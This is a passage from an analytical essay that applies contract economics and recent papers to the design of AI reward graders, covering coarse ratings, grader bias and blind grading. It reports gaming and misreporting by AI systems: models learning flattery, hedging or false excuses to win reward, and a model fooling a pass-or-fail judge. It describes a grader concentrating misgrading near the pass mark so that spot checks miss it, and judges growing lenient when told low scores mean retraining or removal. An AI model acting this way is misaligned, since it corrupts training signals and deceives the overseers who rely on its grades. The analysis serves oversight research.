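| Work in neither | 25% | 6.25 | 0 | 6.25 |

Shirking once saves the worker 1 in effort but adds exactly 1 to the expected loss, so the worker gains nothing, and shirking twice is much worse. Total waste falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because a single threat deters shirking in both periods. Burning is ten times rarer than in the one-period contract, but the rarity itself saves nothing because the amount burned is ten times larger. The contract burns nothing after one good and one bad evaluation because a penalty that depends on a good evaluation in some period would reward the worker for shirking in that period.

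The contract works only if the worker doesn't learn the first result. The penalty can no longer apply after a good first evaluation, so a worker who knew of one would stop making an effort. A worker who made an effort in the first period gets a good evaluation nine times out of ten. Fuchs proves that, without discounting, the optimal contract fails if the worker receives any informative message.

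The expected waste stays at 0.25 however many periods the contract covers, but the penalty becomes absurdly large. Over ten periods it would be 2.5 billion times the cost of effort, with a one in ten billion chance of applying. Even over two periods, 25 would have to be burned, while the lowest fixed wage that compensates the worker is 2.25. The worker would have to pay the difference himself, unless the work is valuable enough to support a much higher wage.

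Fuchs therefore also studies relationships with no end date, in which the only way to destroy value is to end the relationship. The employer pays a fixed wage equal to the expected value of the work, so she neither gains nor loses by firing the worker. She reviews performance at fixed intervals and, if every evaluation since the last review was bad, fires the worker with some probability. Otherwise the worker starts again with a clean record.

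Suppose each period's work is worth 1 more than the effort costs, and both sides value the next period at 99% of the present one. If the employer reviews the worker every period, she fires him with probability 3.4% after a bad evaluation, and the relationship loses 25% of its potential value. If she reviews him every two periods, she fires him with probability 29% after failures in both periods, and the loss falls to 12.6%. Three-period reviews are impossible because the firing probability would have to exceed 100%. More patient parties can use longer intervals, and the loss approaches zero as they become perfectly patient. For parties with limited patience, discarding the record after each review is itself wasteful, and the best contract depends on the worker's whole history.

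MacLeod and Fuchs disagree about how to motivate the worker. MacLeod concludes that the best contract uses bonuses and doesn't need a threat of dismissal. Fuchs proves that any contract in his setting can be replaced by an equivalent one that pays a constant wage, with no bonuses, and gives no feedback until the worker is fired. Fuchs's own one-period case also requires burning money and cannot use dismissal, so the disagreement comes mostly from how long the relationship lasts and what the parties can destroy.

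Withholding feedback is also less useful if workers can judge their own performance. Chan and Zheng (2009) found that the loss grows as the worker's assessment correlates more closely with the employer's, and falls to Fuchs's level only as the correlation disappears. A worker who can tell that the first period went well already has the feedback that the contract was meant to withhold. Chan and Zheng's best contract also depends on the order of the evaluations, so a worker who improves earns more than one who declines with the same number of good evaluations.

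*Vague by Design* (Ostrizek, 2019) studies an employer who cannot commit to delaying all pay until the end, so each period's wage reveals something about the work. Workers who learn that they have little ability become expensive to motivate, because their effort achieves less. The employer does best with an evaluation under which bad work is always punished but good work sometimes goes unrecognised, since a worker who misses a bonus can then attribute it to the evaluation rather than to low ability. If she could commit to delayed payments and keep the results from leaking, full information at the end would be better.

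### Which ratings need a justification

In *Communicating Subjective Evaluations*, Lang (2014) lets the employer give reasons for a rating. Giving reasons takes the employer time and prevents her from rating the work below its true level. Lang gives the example of a business analyst whose client has praised her work. If the partners at her firm justify a poor rating by claiming that the client complained, the analyst knows they are lying, even though she doesn't know what they really think of her. A court cannot tell whether the employer gave reasons, so the contract relies on the worker to report this.

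In the best contract, the employer justifies only poor ratings. Pay rises with performance within the poor ratings, but all good ratings earn the same high wage.

Good ratings, which need no justification, must all pay the same wage, because otherwise the employer would always choose the cheapest of them. Suppose there are five levels of performance, a justification costs her 1, and an unjustified rating pays 10. A justified rating can pay at most 9, because otherwise the wage and the justification together would cost her more than paying 10. The contract might therefore pay 5, 7 and 9 for the three lowest levels, each with a justification, and 10 for the top two without one. The employer doesn't need to distinguish between the top two, which saves her the cost of justifying a lower wage for one of them.

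Poor ratings need evidence in this model because the employer is tempted to give them. With a lenient grader, high scores need evidence instead. In both cases, the developer saves effort by asking for reasons only when the evaluator gives the rating that its incentives favor. Lang's result depends on justifications that limit lying, and a critique that nobody can check does not limit it.

### Avoiding payments to outsiders

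Surplus burning gives the two parties a reason to collude against the contract. After a bad evaluation, 2.5 must go to an outsider, and both would rather split it. If they expect to split it equally, a bad evaluation costs the worker only 1.25, and effort is worth 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 to the worker, half the cost of effort. The employer gains 1.25 by falsely reporting a bad evaluation, so she is again tempted to do so.

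*Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations* (Lang, 2023) avoids the outsider by making pay random after a bad evaluation. This requires the worker to be more risk-averse than the employer. Suppose a wage's value to the worker is its square root, effort subtracts 1 from that value, and the employer cares only about her average payment. After a good evaluation, the worker receives 25 for certain, which is worth 5. After a bad one, the worker receives either 100, with probability one quarter, or nothing, a gamble worth 2.5. The difference of 2.5 is exactly enough to motivate effort, and the employer pays 25 on average whichever evaluation she reports.

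The waste remains in the form of risk. The worker values a certain payment of 6.25 as much as the lottery that costs the employer 25. Both would therefore prefer a fixed sum in between, so the contract has to hold the draw as soon as they have reported. After the draw, whoever came out ahead refuses to renegotiate. Lang suggests that stock options and uncertain arbitration can serve as the lottery in real employment contracts. The design fails completely if the worker doesn't mind risk, and a developer could not assume that a trained model is risk-averse.

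If the worker understands what the employer wants and can judge the work by that standard, the contract can use the lottery only when the employer's evaluation and the worker's self-assessment disagree. Honest parties then rarely or never face it, and in some cases the contract performs as well as one with verifiable evaluations. The worker's self-knowledge undermined Fuchs's delayed verdict, but it helps in Lang's contract because the worker's report can expose a false evaluation. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, found that honesty is harder to secure when the worker reports first and the report affects the worker's pay, particularly with experts such as physicians and financial advisers.

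With several workers, the employer can fix the total bonus in advance and use the ratings only to divide it. *Relational Contracts With and Between Agents* (Baldenius and Glover, 2010) examines such bonus pools as a remedy for the employer's temptation to understate performance. Fuchs shows that a tournament between two workers can work without burning money, because one worker receives whatever the other loses and the employer pays the same total. Group-relative training divides reward in a similar way, because the weights within a group add up to zero whatever scores the grader gives. Other economists have added outside reviewers or workers who rate each other. But a fixed total doesn't restrain an evaluator who cares which worker wins.

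### A payer or a supervisor with favourites

In large firms, the person who rates the work seldom pays for it. Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, study supervisors who use their discretion to reward the subordinates they like. This harms the firm because rewards become arbitrary and jobs go to the wrong people. But supervisors value authority over their subordinates, so removing all discretion also has a drawback.

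Burning does not solve this problem, because the supervisor would not have received the money that the employer saved. It can also give the supervisor a stronger reason to misreport. Suppose a supervisor gains 0.2 from each unit of a favourite's pay and loses 0.3 by giving a false rating. If a bad evaluation lowers pay by 2.5, changing it to a good one is worth 0.5 to the supervisor, so the favourite always gets a good rating and stops working. The supervisor stays honest only if the reduction is at most 1.5. Effort is then worth only 0.6 to the worker, who needs at least 1 to find it worthwhile, so in this example no reduction both keeps the ratings honest and motivates the worker.

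Where effort can vary by degrees, the firm can choose something in between. Prendergast and Topel find that it will make pay less sensitive to performance, even if workers are indifferent to risk, because this reduces what a biased supervisor can give away. MacLeod also prescribes compressed pay, but because it reduces the value that a truthful payer has to destroy. Prendergast and Topel also expect firms to tie wages to jobs and to adopt bureaucratic rules for allocating rewards, although everyone knows that the rules will sometimes be wrong. Checking supervisors' decisions directly has its own problems, such as creating "yes men". A grader trained to agree with the developer's spot checks could fail in the same way, by learning to predict the developer's opinion instead of assessing the work.

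An AI grader is much more like the supervisor with favourites than the employer who pays. The grader loses nothing by giving a high score, and the developer saves nothing when the score is low, because the reward in training is only a number. The grader's bias applies to particular kinds of content, as when OpenAI's reward signal favoured goblins, and doesn't necessarily lower every score. Destroying reward after a low score would mainly penalise the outputs that the grader is already biased against. To influence a grader that has its own goal, the developer would have to destroy something that serves that goal.

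The exception is a grader that a developer trains to find faults and rewards for each one it reports. Such a grader can earn more reward by calling good work bad, much like an employer who keeps the bonus after giving a bad rating. Lang's rule of demanding reasons for bad ratings then applies directly, as does the principle behind burning, that the evaluator's reward should not depend on its verdict.

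MacLeod also points out that a biased evaluation can hide its own effects. If an employer discriminates against a worker, the worker earns less and, because effort brings less reward, also performs worse. Comparing the pay of workers who perform equally well then understates the discrimination. The same could happen in training if a grader marks down correct but blunt answers. The model would get less reward for improving those answers, and they may become worse. An audit late in training that compares blunt and flattering answers of equal quality would miss this decline.

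### Leniency and bunching in human ratings

Human ratings tend to be too high and too similar. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, cite research in which 60 to 70% of employees received one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. In the 1980s, the drug company Merck used a scale with thirteen categories, but the vast majority of employees fell into the top five, and over 70% into just three. The same pattern appears in surveys, laboratory studies and company records. Managers are more lenient when ratings determine pay, when they know little about the employee's competence, and when they have a close relationship with the employee.

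An employer who gave in to the temptation to save money would rate people too low. We would expect high ratings from a supervisor who spends someone else's money and has some sympathy for the people being rated. The high ratings found in human evaluations therefore also point towards the supervisor's problem, though they do not prove that supervisors are biased.

Golman and Bhatia show that a manager who wants to be accurate can still be lenient if they consider it worse to underrate someone than to overrate them. In their example, competence averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8, the manager's observations have an error with a standard deviation of 6, and underrating is six times as bad as overrating. An employee who appears to deserve 60 receives 61.5, and one who appears to deserve 40 receives 48.7. The manager first moves both estimates towards the average, because extreme observations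 are partly luck, and then adds 5.1 points to each to guard against underrating. The gap between the two employees shrinks from 20 points to 12.8, and the least competent receive the most inflated ratings. If the observations had no error, the same manager would rate everyone accurately.

Lang goes further and derives both leniency and bunching from a contract between unbiased parties. The employer pays top wages to more than just the best performers because doing so saves the cost of justifying finer distinctions. Companies that respond by retraining supervisors, or by forcing ratings to follow a bell curve as General Electric did under Jack Welch, may therefore be interfering with a sensible arrangement. However, Lang's model does not explain why leniency should increase with the closeness of manager and employee. Sympathy explains this, either as favouritism or as a stronger reluctance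 to underrate a particular person.

Bunched high scores from an AI grader are equally ambiguous. They may come from a preference for the outputs, caution under uncertainty, or a rubric that doesn't reward fine distinctions. The earlier test of giving the grader the missing facts helps separate these causes, because in Golman and Bhatia's model both leniency and bunching shrink as the evaluator's information improves. If the scores spread out and fall once the grader has a reference answer or the results of running the code, uncertainty was at least part of the cause.

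## Coarse ratings

When a grader's scores bunch near the top of the scale, a developer can ask for finer distinctions or use a coarse rating with only a few levels, such as pass or fail. The four arguments for a coarse rating rest on different assumptions about the grader, so an experiment that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Four reasons for fewer levels

One reason to use coarse ratings is credibility. In the cheap-talk model, a biased grader can report honestly only on a scale with a few wide bands. This applies to a grader that adapts its reports to how the developer uses them, so it is not a reason to round a frozen reward model's scores.

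Noise is a reason to use coarse ratings even when the grader is frozen. Two equally good outputs may get scores of 7.1 and 7.3. Group-relative training compares outputs only with each other, so if all the outputs in a group are equally good, the training signal is entirely noise. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this worse, because scores of 7.1 and 7.3 then produce the same weights as scores of 2 and 9. Rounding removes the small differences, but it helps only if real differences in quality are larger than the noise.

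A developer may also use a short scale to limit how much a biased grader can favour particular outputs, but this works only when few outputs lie just below a cut-off. Suppose a grader adds half a point to flattering outputs on a ten-point scale, and quality varies evenly from 0 to 10. On that scale, nearly all flattering outputs gain 5% of the full reward. If the grader instead gives only a pass or fail, with a pass mark of 6, the bias affects only the 5% of flattering outputs that deserve between 5.5 and 6, but those go from no reward to full reward. The average gain is practically the same, as it would be with three levels or seven.

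Finally, scores can carry information unrelated to quality, such as a grader's taste in animals. Scores with fewer levels carry less of it, but this doesn't protect the graded model over a long training run, where the amount of information per score isn't what limits the grader's influence.

(The economic case for compressed pay doesn't carry over, because an AI grader's low scores destroy nothing of value.)

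### Removing differences that mean nothing

The noise argument has the most developed support. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good outputs. For example, given the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", the reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both answers are correct, since Djokovic won the singles and Farah won the doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

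Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal outputs gets the higher score. Specificity is the probability that two equally good outputs get the same score, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity. For both measures, scores that differ by less than a tolerance, ε, count as tied. Benchmarks for reward models mostly test discriminative ability, and the best models agree with human preferences on 94% of RewardBench.

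A reward model can discriminate perfectly and still be very oversensitive. Suppose outputs are either good or bad, and each score is the output's quality plus noise smaller than half the gap between good and bad. Every good output then outscores every bad one, but two good outputs almost never get the same score. We can treat scores as equal when they differ by less than a tolerance ε, measured as a fraction of the gap. If the noise is uniformly distributed over its range, discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). A larger tolerance improves specificity but makes the reward model miss more real differences. The average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, when ε is 2/3. Rating each output only as good or bad, with a cut-off halfway between the two, gives 1 on both measures.

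The disturbance can be random error or a consistent preference that the graded model learns to satisfy, so the theorem also covers mild grader bias. But it assumes that the bias never exceeds half the gap in quality and that the developer knows where the halfway point is.

In practice the developer doesn't know, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the levels afresh for every prompt, with an algorithm they call reward clustering:

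1. The reward model scores each output in the group.
2. It also scores each output four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of its units. The spread of these scores gives a standard deviation, σ, for each output.
3. For each pair of outputs, the algorithm calculates the probability that their rewards differ by less than a chosen amount, Δ. If d is the difference between their scores and s = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), this is Φ((Δ − d)/s) − Φ((−Δ − d)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
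4. The algorithm merges outputs into clusters as long as every pair within a cluster has a probability above a threshold, p*.
5. It ranks the clusters by their average score, and each output's reward is the rank of its cluster.

For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and p* is 0.8. Suppose three outputs score 0, 5 and 11, each with a standard deviation of 3. The probability that two scores differ by at most Δ is 88% for the lower pair, 83% for the upper pair and 41% for the outer pair. The lower two outputs merge first. The third could have merged with the middle one alone, but it is too far from the lowest, so it gets its own level. If all outputs in a group are close enough to merge, they share one level and the group has no effect on training.

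The researchers tested the method on prompts with several right answers from RewardBench 2, counting scores within 10% of the group's spread as ties.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Clustered | Specificity, raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

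The average of the two measures rose for all four models, but GRM's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 35.3% on the benchmark's own measure, which requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one.

To see what happens in training, they built a reward model with a known flaw. Most of its training comparisons favoured outputs that followed instructions, but 20% favoured hedged outputs, with words like "possibly", over equally correct confident ones. A model trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions and then got worse, as its answers filled with "possibly". Clustering reduced the hedging and preserved performance on the main task. This test suits the method, because an output either follows a checkable instruction or doesn't, and the flaw was weaker than the main preference.

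They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four ordinary reward models, at two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Three test sets made this 24 comparisons, with three runs each. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and never did worse by that margin, but three runs make this a weak test. Under Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, clustering lowered the average score on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 51.6 to 33.4, which doesn't count as a loss because one run collapsed and raised the standard deviation to 28.3. Some of the gains also only mean that training did less harm. Under GRM and the weaker penalty, the model's MATH score fell from 47.2 before this training to 39.5 with raw rewards and 45.9 with clustered ones.

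### Experiments on the number of levels

If coarse ratings help by removing noise, the number of levels should matter little when the reward has no noise. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained a model to click on the right element of a computer screen. The reward had no noise because a fixed rule set it according to how far the click landed from the edge of a box that a person had drawn. With 2, 4, 6 and 8 reward levels, the average scores over three benchmarks were 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8. They didn't use AI judges, which they considered too unreliable, so the result doesn't show how a biased or noisy grader would behave on each scale.

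Results with noisier graders are mixed. *CoRPO* (2025) compared a four-point scale with a scale from 0 to 10. On tasks like those in training, the coarser scale raised the average result over 16 attempts from 0.37 to 0.56, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 0.85 to 0.83. The four-point scale (−2, −1, 1 and 2) also had no neutral middle, which may explain some of the gain.

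*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found more benefit from the finer scale. In group-relative training, scores from 0 to 10 gave a higher average result than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. The finer scale did better in seven of the eight comparisons that used GPT-OSS-20B, the more capable judge, but in only three of the other eight. A capable judge's small distinctions are more likely to reflect real differences in quality.

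Finer scores also produce fewer ties. If all outputs in a group get the same verdict, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight outputs per group, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups at a 50% pass rate, 43% at a 90% pass rate, and 66% at a 95% pass rate. A pass mark that suits the start of training wastes more groups as the model improves.

Preference optimisation has a similar problem, because two outputs with the same rating don't form a preference pair. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used this training to make a model less toxic. Five-point ratings reduced its toxicity score by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ratings by 0.198. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied agreement between judges and humans rather than training, and found it was also highest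 on a scale of moderate length, from 0 to 5.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used pass-or-fail rewards for a much more subjective task, training a chatbot to be an empathetic companion. One reward is 1 if a judge thinks a human is more likely than a machine to have written the reply, and 0 otherwise. The other requires the reply to beat a reference answer of middling quality. They argue that reward models which output a single number fail to use a language model's ability to reason and encourage reward hacking. They also compare a scalar reward model with a judge that reasons before giving a verdict, but the two differ in more than their number of levels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a coarse scale.

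Their experience also shows that a model can still fool a judge that only gives pass or fail ratings. When they used leading commercial models to decide whether a reply sounded human, the reward kept rising while the replies became stranger, so they had to train their own judge.

### What a pass rate can hide

Developers usually monitor training through the grader's scores, and pass-or-fail scores can hide changes in the outputs. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as a comparison between an unreported score and a cut-off. If every output's distance from the cut-off grows by the same factor, no verdict changes. With a pass mark of 6 and a factor of 1.5, outputs at 4, 5 and 8 move to 3, 4.5 and 9. The failing outputs have become worse, but the pass rate is the same. If a grader applies several criteria, the distances can grow by a different factor for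 each criterion without changing which criteria any output passes.

Adding a third grade makes such a stretch visible. Suppose the judge also separates "partly met" from "not met" at a score of 4. An output that scored 4.5 then moves to 3.75 and falls from "partly met" to "not met". Cole proves that if the scores follow a normal distribution before and after the change, and both cut-offs stay fixed, every stretch alters the distribution of grades.

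To check this, Cole trained a small Qwen model on mathematics and science problems, with a larger Qwen model judging seven criteria. Cole then stretched the fitted scores for one criterion at a time. All 14 stretches changed the three-grade results, but none changed the pass-or-fail results. When the scores were stretched by a factor of 1.5, a statistical test on 1,024 outputs would detect the change at least 96.5% of the time if the tester knew both score distributions exactly, which a developer would not.

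An output can change without changing grade. On the three-grade scale above, anything between 4 and 6 counts as partly met. Adding grades narrows these ranges but never eliminates them. Even exact scores can't distinguish real improvement from a style that raises all the criteria in the same proportions. Cole constructs two versions of a model whose predicted accuracy differs by 18 percentage points, although each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades is as common in one version as in the other. Four searches through real outputs found no natural example of such an exact match, so ordinary training may not produce one.

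The blind spot to flattering style is the more dangerous of the two, because a style that makes every criterion look better earns reward. A stretch changes no verdict, so it earns no reward and training doesn't push the model towards it. The third grade removes the ambiguity that training is less likely to exploit.

The guarantee also depends on the judge's cut-offs staying fixed, but they drifted on the mathematics problems by more than sampling error would explain. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Cole's model of ordinary improvement predicted the grades less accurately than assuming no change. Cole suggests that progress on varied clinical tasks may come one criterion at a time.

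Cole recommends rewarding at least three grades. This seems to conflict with the case for rounding, but a developer can record fine scores to monitor the model and train it on coarser ones. Training also puts less pressure on the fine scores, since small changes in them no longer affect the reward.

### What scores carry besides quality

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores can pass on a preference unrelated to the task. The judge was a copy of the graded model that favoured one animal, such as the elephant, because of its system prompt or additional training. The graded model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, without naming any animal, and its reward was the log probability that the judge assigned to the list. The graded model never saw anything the judge wrote.

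Any training shifts a model's preferences somewhat, so Kim and Choi paired each run with another that had the same starting point and prompts but a judge that favoured a different animal. They measured the log ratio of the probabilities the graded model gave to the first animal's name and the second's, averaged over 40 questions about preferences. The transfer, S, is half the difference between the two runs' changes in this log ratio after 80 training steps.

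Kim and Choi tested 48 settings, combining two graded models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings because too few of the lists followed the required format. In 18 of the remaining 46, the graded model's preference moved towards its judge's animal by more than chance would explain. The effects were small. An S of 0.035 means the relative probability of the two names differed by 7% between the paired runs, and the largest established effect, 0.082, corresponds to 18%. The animal the model named changed in only two of the twelve settings where they sampled its answers, and neither result remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

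The judge's preference showed up in ordinary features of the lists. Judges gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, or to numbers of a certain size. In two settings, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the paired judges differed, a few per cent of its variance, and the transfer disappeared. They also made some judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In some settings, this shifted the model's answers about itself by up to one percentage point, measured by the choices its probabilities implied. In two settings, though, the model's preference moved away from the judge's.

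Making ratings coarser does not necessarily block such a faint signal. When Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with ranks, which discards the distances between them, the transfer did not detectably change. A ranking of eight outputs can carry log₂(8!), or about 15.3 bits, and pass-or-fail verdicts on the same outputs can carry up to 8 bits. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge can transmit an unrelated preference even through labels that mark only the better of two outputs.

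Pass-or-fail ratings limit how much a grader can convey in each label, but the total grows with the number of labels. A pass-or-fail label carries at most one bit and a ten-level label about 3.3, so a developer who switches from ten levels to pass or fail but collects 3.3 times as many labels has not lowered the total limit. With 100,000 pass-or-fail labels, the grader can send up to 100,000 bits, enough for about 2,000 words of plain text. If 90% of outputs pass, the limit falls to about 47,000 bits, because predictable labels carry less information. Most of those bits may concern quality, but the grader needs only 10 to pick out one of a thousand possible traits.

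How often a bias is repeated matters more than how much information each rating can carry. Suppose a grader passes half of all outputs, then starts to favour some trait, and this flips 1% of its labels in the same direction. Among 100 labels, the bias flips one, while chance alone gives the number of passes a standard deviation of 5. Among 100,000 labels, it flips 1,000, and the standard deviation is only 158. A training update that adds up all these labels can therefore pick up a bias too small to notice in a sample of 100.

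In Kim and Choi's experiments, changing the grader had a clearer effect than discarding the distances between scores. When the grader came from a different model family, none of the 46 settings met their standard for transfer, and neither did any of 16 combinations with larger graders. These graders still had preferences, but they favoured different lists, which did not move the graded model in the same direction. A developer could therefore choose a grader unrelated to the graded model, but this would not address an open bias towards flattery, which any model can learn to satisfy.

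### Where to put the cut-off

The best place for a cut-off is in a gap between scores. If answers are either right or wrong and the grader's bias is less than half the difference between the scores of right and wrong answers, a cut-off halfway between those scores makes the bias harmless. Under the assumptions of Viswanathan and colleagues, a cut-off through the middle of a class of equally good outputs gives different verdicts to half of all pairs within it. Moving the cut-off a quarter of the gap away from the middle only reduces the share to 37.5%. They also tried a cut-off at each group's median score, which did worse on average than the raw scores for all four reward models. A median splits every group in half, even when all its outputs are equally good.

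Essays and advice have no such gap, because some outputs fall just below any pass mark. Suppose the quality of a model's outputs is normally distributed with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the outputs flatter, regardless of their quality, and the grader adds half a point for flattery.

| Pass mark | Plain outputs that pass | Flattering outputs that pass | Flattering share of all passes |
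|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 93% | 53% |
| 5 | 50% | 69% | 58% |
| 6 | 16% | 31% | 66% |
| 7 | 2% | 7% | 75% |

A pass mark of 5 produces the fewest tied groups, so the model learns most from it, but it also gives flattering outputs their largest advantage, 19 percentage points. A demanding mark reduces that advantage in percentage points, but most of the few outputs that pass, and so get reinforced in training, are flattering. An easy mark keeps the passing outputs most balanced between flattering and other outputs. In the cheap-talk model, a lenient grader's top band has to be the widest, which also supports an easy mark for such a grader.

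A low pass mark soon stops being useful, because almost every output passes. If the developer raises it as the model improves, many outputs are again near the cut-off, where half a point gained through flattery helps an output pass as much as half a point gained through quality, and flattery is often easier to learn.

A grader with its own goal has a further reason to concentrate its misgrading on outputs near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 6. A spot check will expose the grader if it passes an output that deserves a 2, but passing one that deserves a 5.8 looks like an honest disagreement, and the output still gets the full reward. When 5% of outputs are that close, a random check of 200 includes only about 10 of them. The developer can use a finer score to find close cases and check them more often. But if the grader supplies that score, it can hide a borderline output by giving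 it an 8, so the score should come from a different source.

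## Withholding information from the grader

Extra information usually makes a grader more accurate, and in Golman and Bhatia's model also less lenient. Yet a developer can sometimes get better feedback from blind grading, which deliberately keeps some information from the grader. A fact that helps a grader estimate quality may also help it act on a bias, or lead it to apply a different standard. (Fuchs's contract kept results from the worker. In blind grading, the evaluator is the one who knows less.)

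### Blind and informed review

*Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) studies an evaluator who accepts or rejects a project after receiving a subjective signal of its quality. She cannot commit in advance to a standard for acceptance, only to whether she will know the worker's ability when she judges the project (informed review) or not (blind review).

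Suppose effort raises the chance of a good project from 85% to 95% for an able worker, and from 5% to 15% for a weak one. The evaluator's signal is right 80% of the time. She gains 1 by accepting a good project, loses 1 by accepting a bad one and gets nothing by rejecting, so she accepts a project if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good.

If the grader knows that the worker is able, she accepts even after a bad signal, because she is still at least 59% confident. If she knows that the worker is weak, she rejects even after a good signal, because she is still at most 41% confident. Neither worker makes any effort, because effort never changes her verdict.

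Now suppose she doesn't know who the worker is, and half of all workers are able. She accepts after a good signal and rejects after a bad one. Effort then raises the chance of acceptance by 6 percentage points, and a worker who values acceptance at 100 will make an effort that costs 5.

| Policy | Evaluator's average gain from an able worker | From a weak worker |
|---|---|---|
| Informed review | 0.70 (accepts everything, no effort) | 0 (rejects everything, no effort) |
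| Blind review | 0.75 (follows the signal, effort) | −0.05 (follows the signal, effort) |

Blind review gains 0.05 on each able worker and loses 0.05 on each weak one, so here the evaluator prefers it when more than half of the workers are able. (Above about 81%, she would be tempted to accept an anonymous project even after a bad signal.) Taylor and Yildirim find the same pattern in general, and also find that blind review does better when acceptance is worth a lot to the worker or when the signal is precise. If acceptance were worth only 80 in the example, effort would return 4.8. If the signal were instead right only 70% of the time, effort would return 4. Neither return would cover the cost of effort, so blind review would discard information without motivating anyone.

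Commitment would be better than either policy. An evaluator who could commit to rejecting an able worker's project after a bad signal would get 0.75 from able workers and still reject all the weak ones. Taylor and Yildirim show that without this commitment, informed review is too lenient towards able workers and too strict towards weak ones. An evaluator who can't commit can partly substitute for it by not learning the worker's ability.

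Training also depends on the link between the work and the verdict, even though a graded model doesn't choose how hard to try. If a grader passes or fails everything from a model because of its reputation, every output in a group gets the same verdict and the model learns nothing from them. Hiding the model's identity loses little information here, because one model wrote the whole group and its identity can't help rank the outputs. Track records do carry information when a developer uses a grader to choose between different models.

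Evaluators may make poor use of information about who produced the work. *Blinded versus unblinded review*, a field study of peer review, found that scores from reviewers who could see authors' names (single-blind) predicted later publication about as well as scores from reviewers who could not (double-blind). The reviewers who saw the names should have had an advantage, because a well-known name may itself help an author get published.

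*First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) models auditions with a prejudiced evaluator, whereas Taylor and Yildirim's evaluator has no prejudice. The evaluator values a musician's performance plus their ability, minus a penalty if the musician is a woman. Everyone knows the size of the penalty. Above a certain size, the evaluator prefers a blind audition even by his own biased standard, because only able applicants then take part and they prepare thoroughly. With a small penalty, a blind audition attracts weaker applicants. The advantage of a blind audition also becomes uncertain if performance depends too much on luck.

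In a footnote, Droege gives a second reading of the model, in which an unbiased manager chooses the form of the audition and a possibly biased evaluator decides whom to hire. A developer who chooses what a biased grader will see is in the manager's position.

### Staying ignorant of excuses

Information about why work failed can also weaken incentives. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that making it easier for an employer to learn about a worker's performance can make her threats less credible. Suppose she threatens to replace anyone whose project fails. If she knows only that the project failed, she will carry out the threat, because failure suggests a lack of talent. If she can easily find out that the worker is talented, she will want to keep him, so a talented worker who expects this has less reason to try.

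An owner and a manager may both want the owner to know less. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, identify conditions under which the two choose to restrict what the owner can monitor because they could otherwise renegotiate the contract. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, finds that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen a worker's incentive to reveal what he knows.

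A frozen grader's standards don't change during training, but it may still give credit for excuses. Suppose a model's code fails its tests, and the model adds a note blaming a missing software library. If the grader gives partial credit for the note, training reinforces such notes whether or not they are true. The notes earn no credit if the grader receives only the test results.

Hiding the excuse sometimes makes the model lose reward for a failure it didn't cause. This doesn't matter much if the library was missing in every attempt, since all the scores then fall equally. If it was missing in only some, the scores become noisier. The developer can avoid that by checking the system log and removing the affected attempts before grading, which makes the excuse unnecessary.

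### What the verdict will lead to

The earlier finding that judges change their verdicts with the expected consequences comes from a large experiment. Gupta and colleagues collected 1,520 outputs and had three judges assess each one under four system prompts, which made 18,240 judgments. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The neutral prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. The other three added a message about the consequences of the evaluation:

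- models with consistently low scores would undergo mandatory retraining;
- models with consistently low safety scores would be permanently removed from service;
- models with consistently high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

The outputs were safe answers, refusals, overtly harmful answers and subtly harmful answers. One subtly harmful answer accurately describes which household chemicals react with each other but omits the warnings. The researchers expected the first two messages to make judges lenient and the third to make them strict, because under the third, passing a harmful model would expose millions of people to it.

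They report that the share of outputs flagged as unsafe stayed the same or fell in 58 of 72 comparisons, but their detailed results contain 56 such cases. The judge became more lenient in 46 of these, and the share did not change in the other 10. In the remaining 16 comparisons, the judge became stricter. The comparisons cover two sets of safety prompts, HarmBench and WildGuard, and the averages calculated from the detailed results differ considerably between them.

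| Message | Average change in outputs flagged, HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
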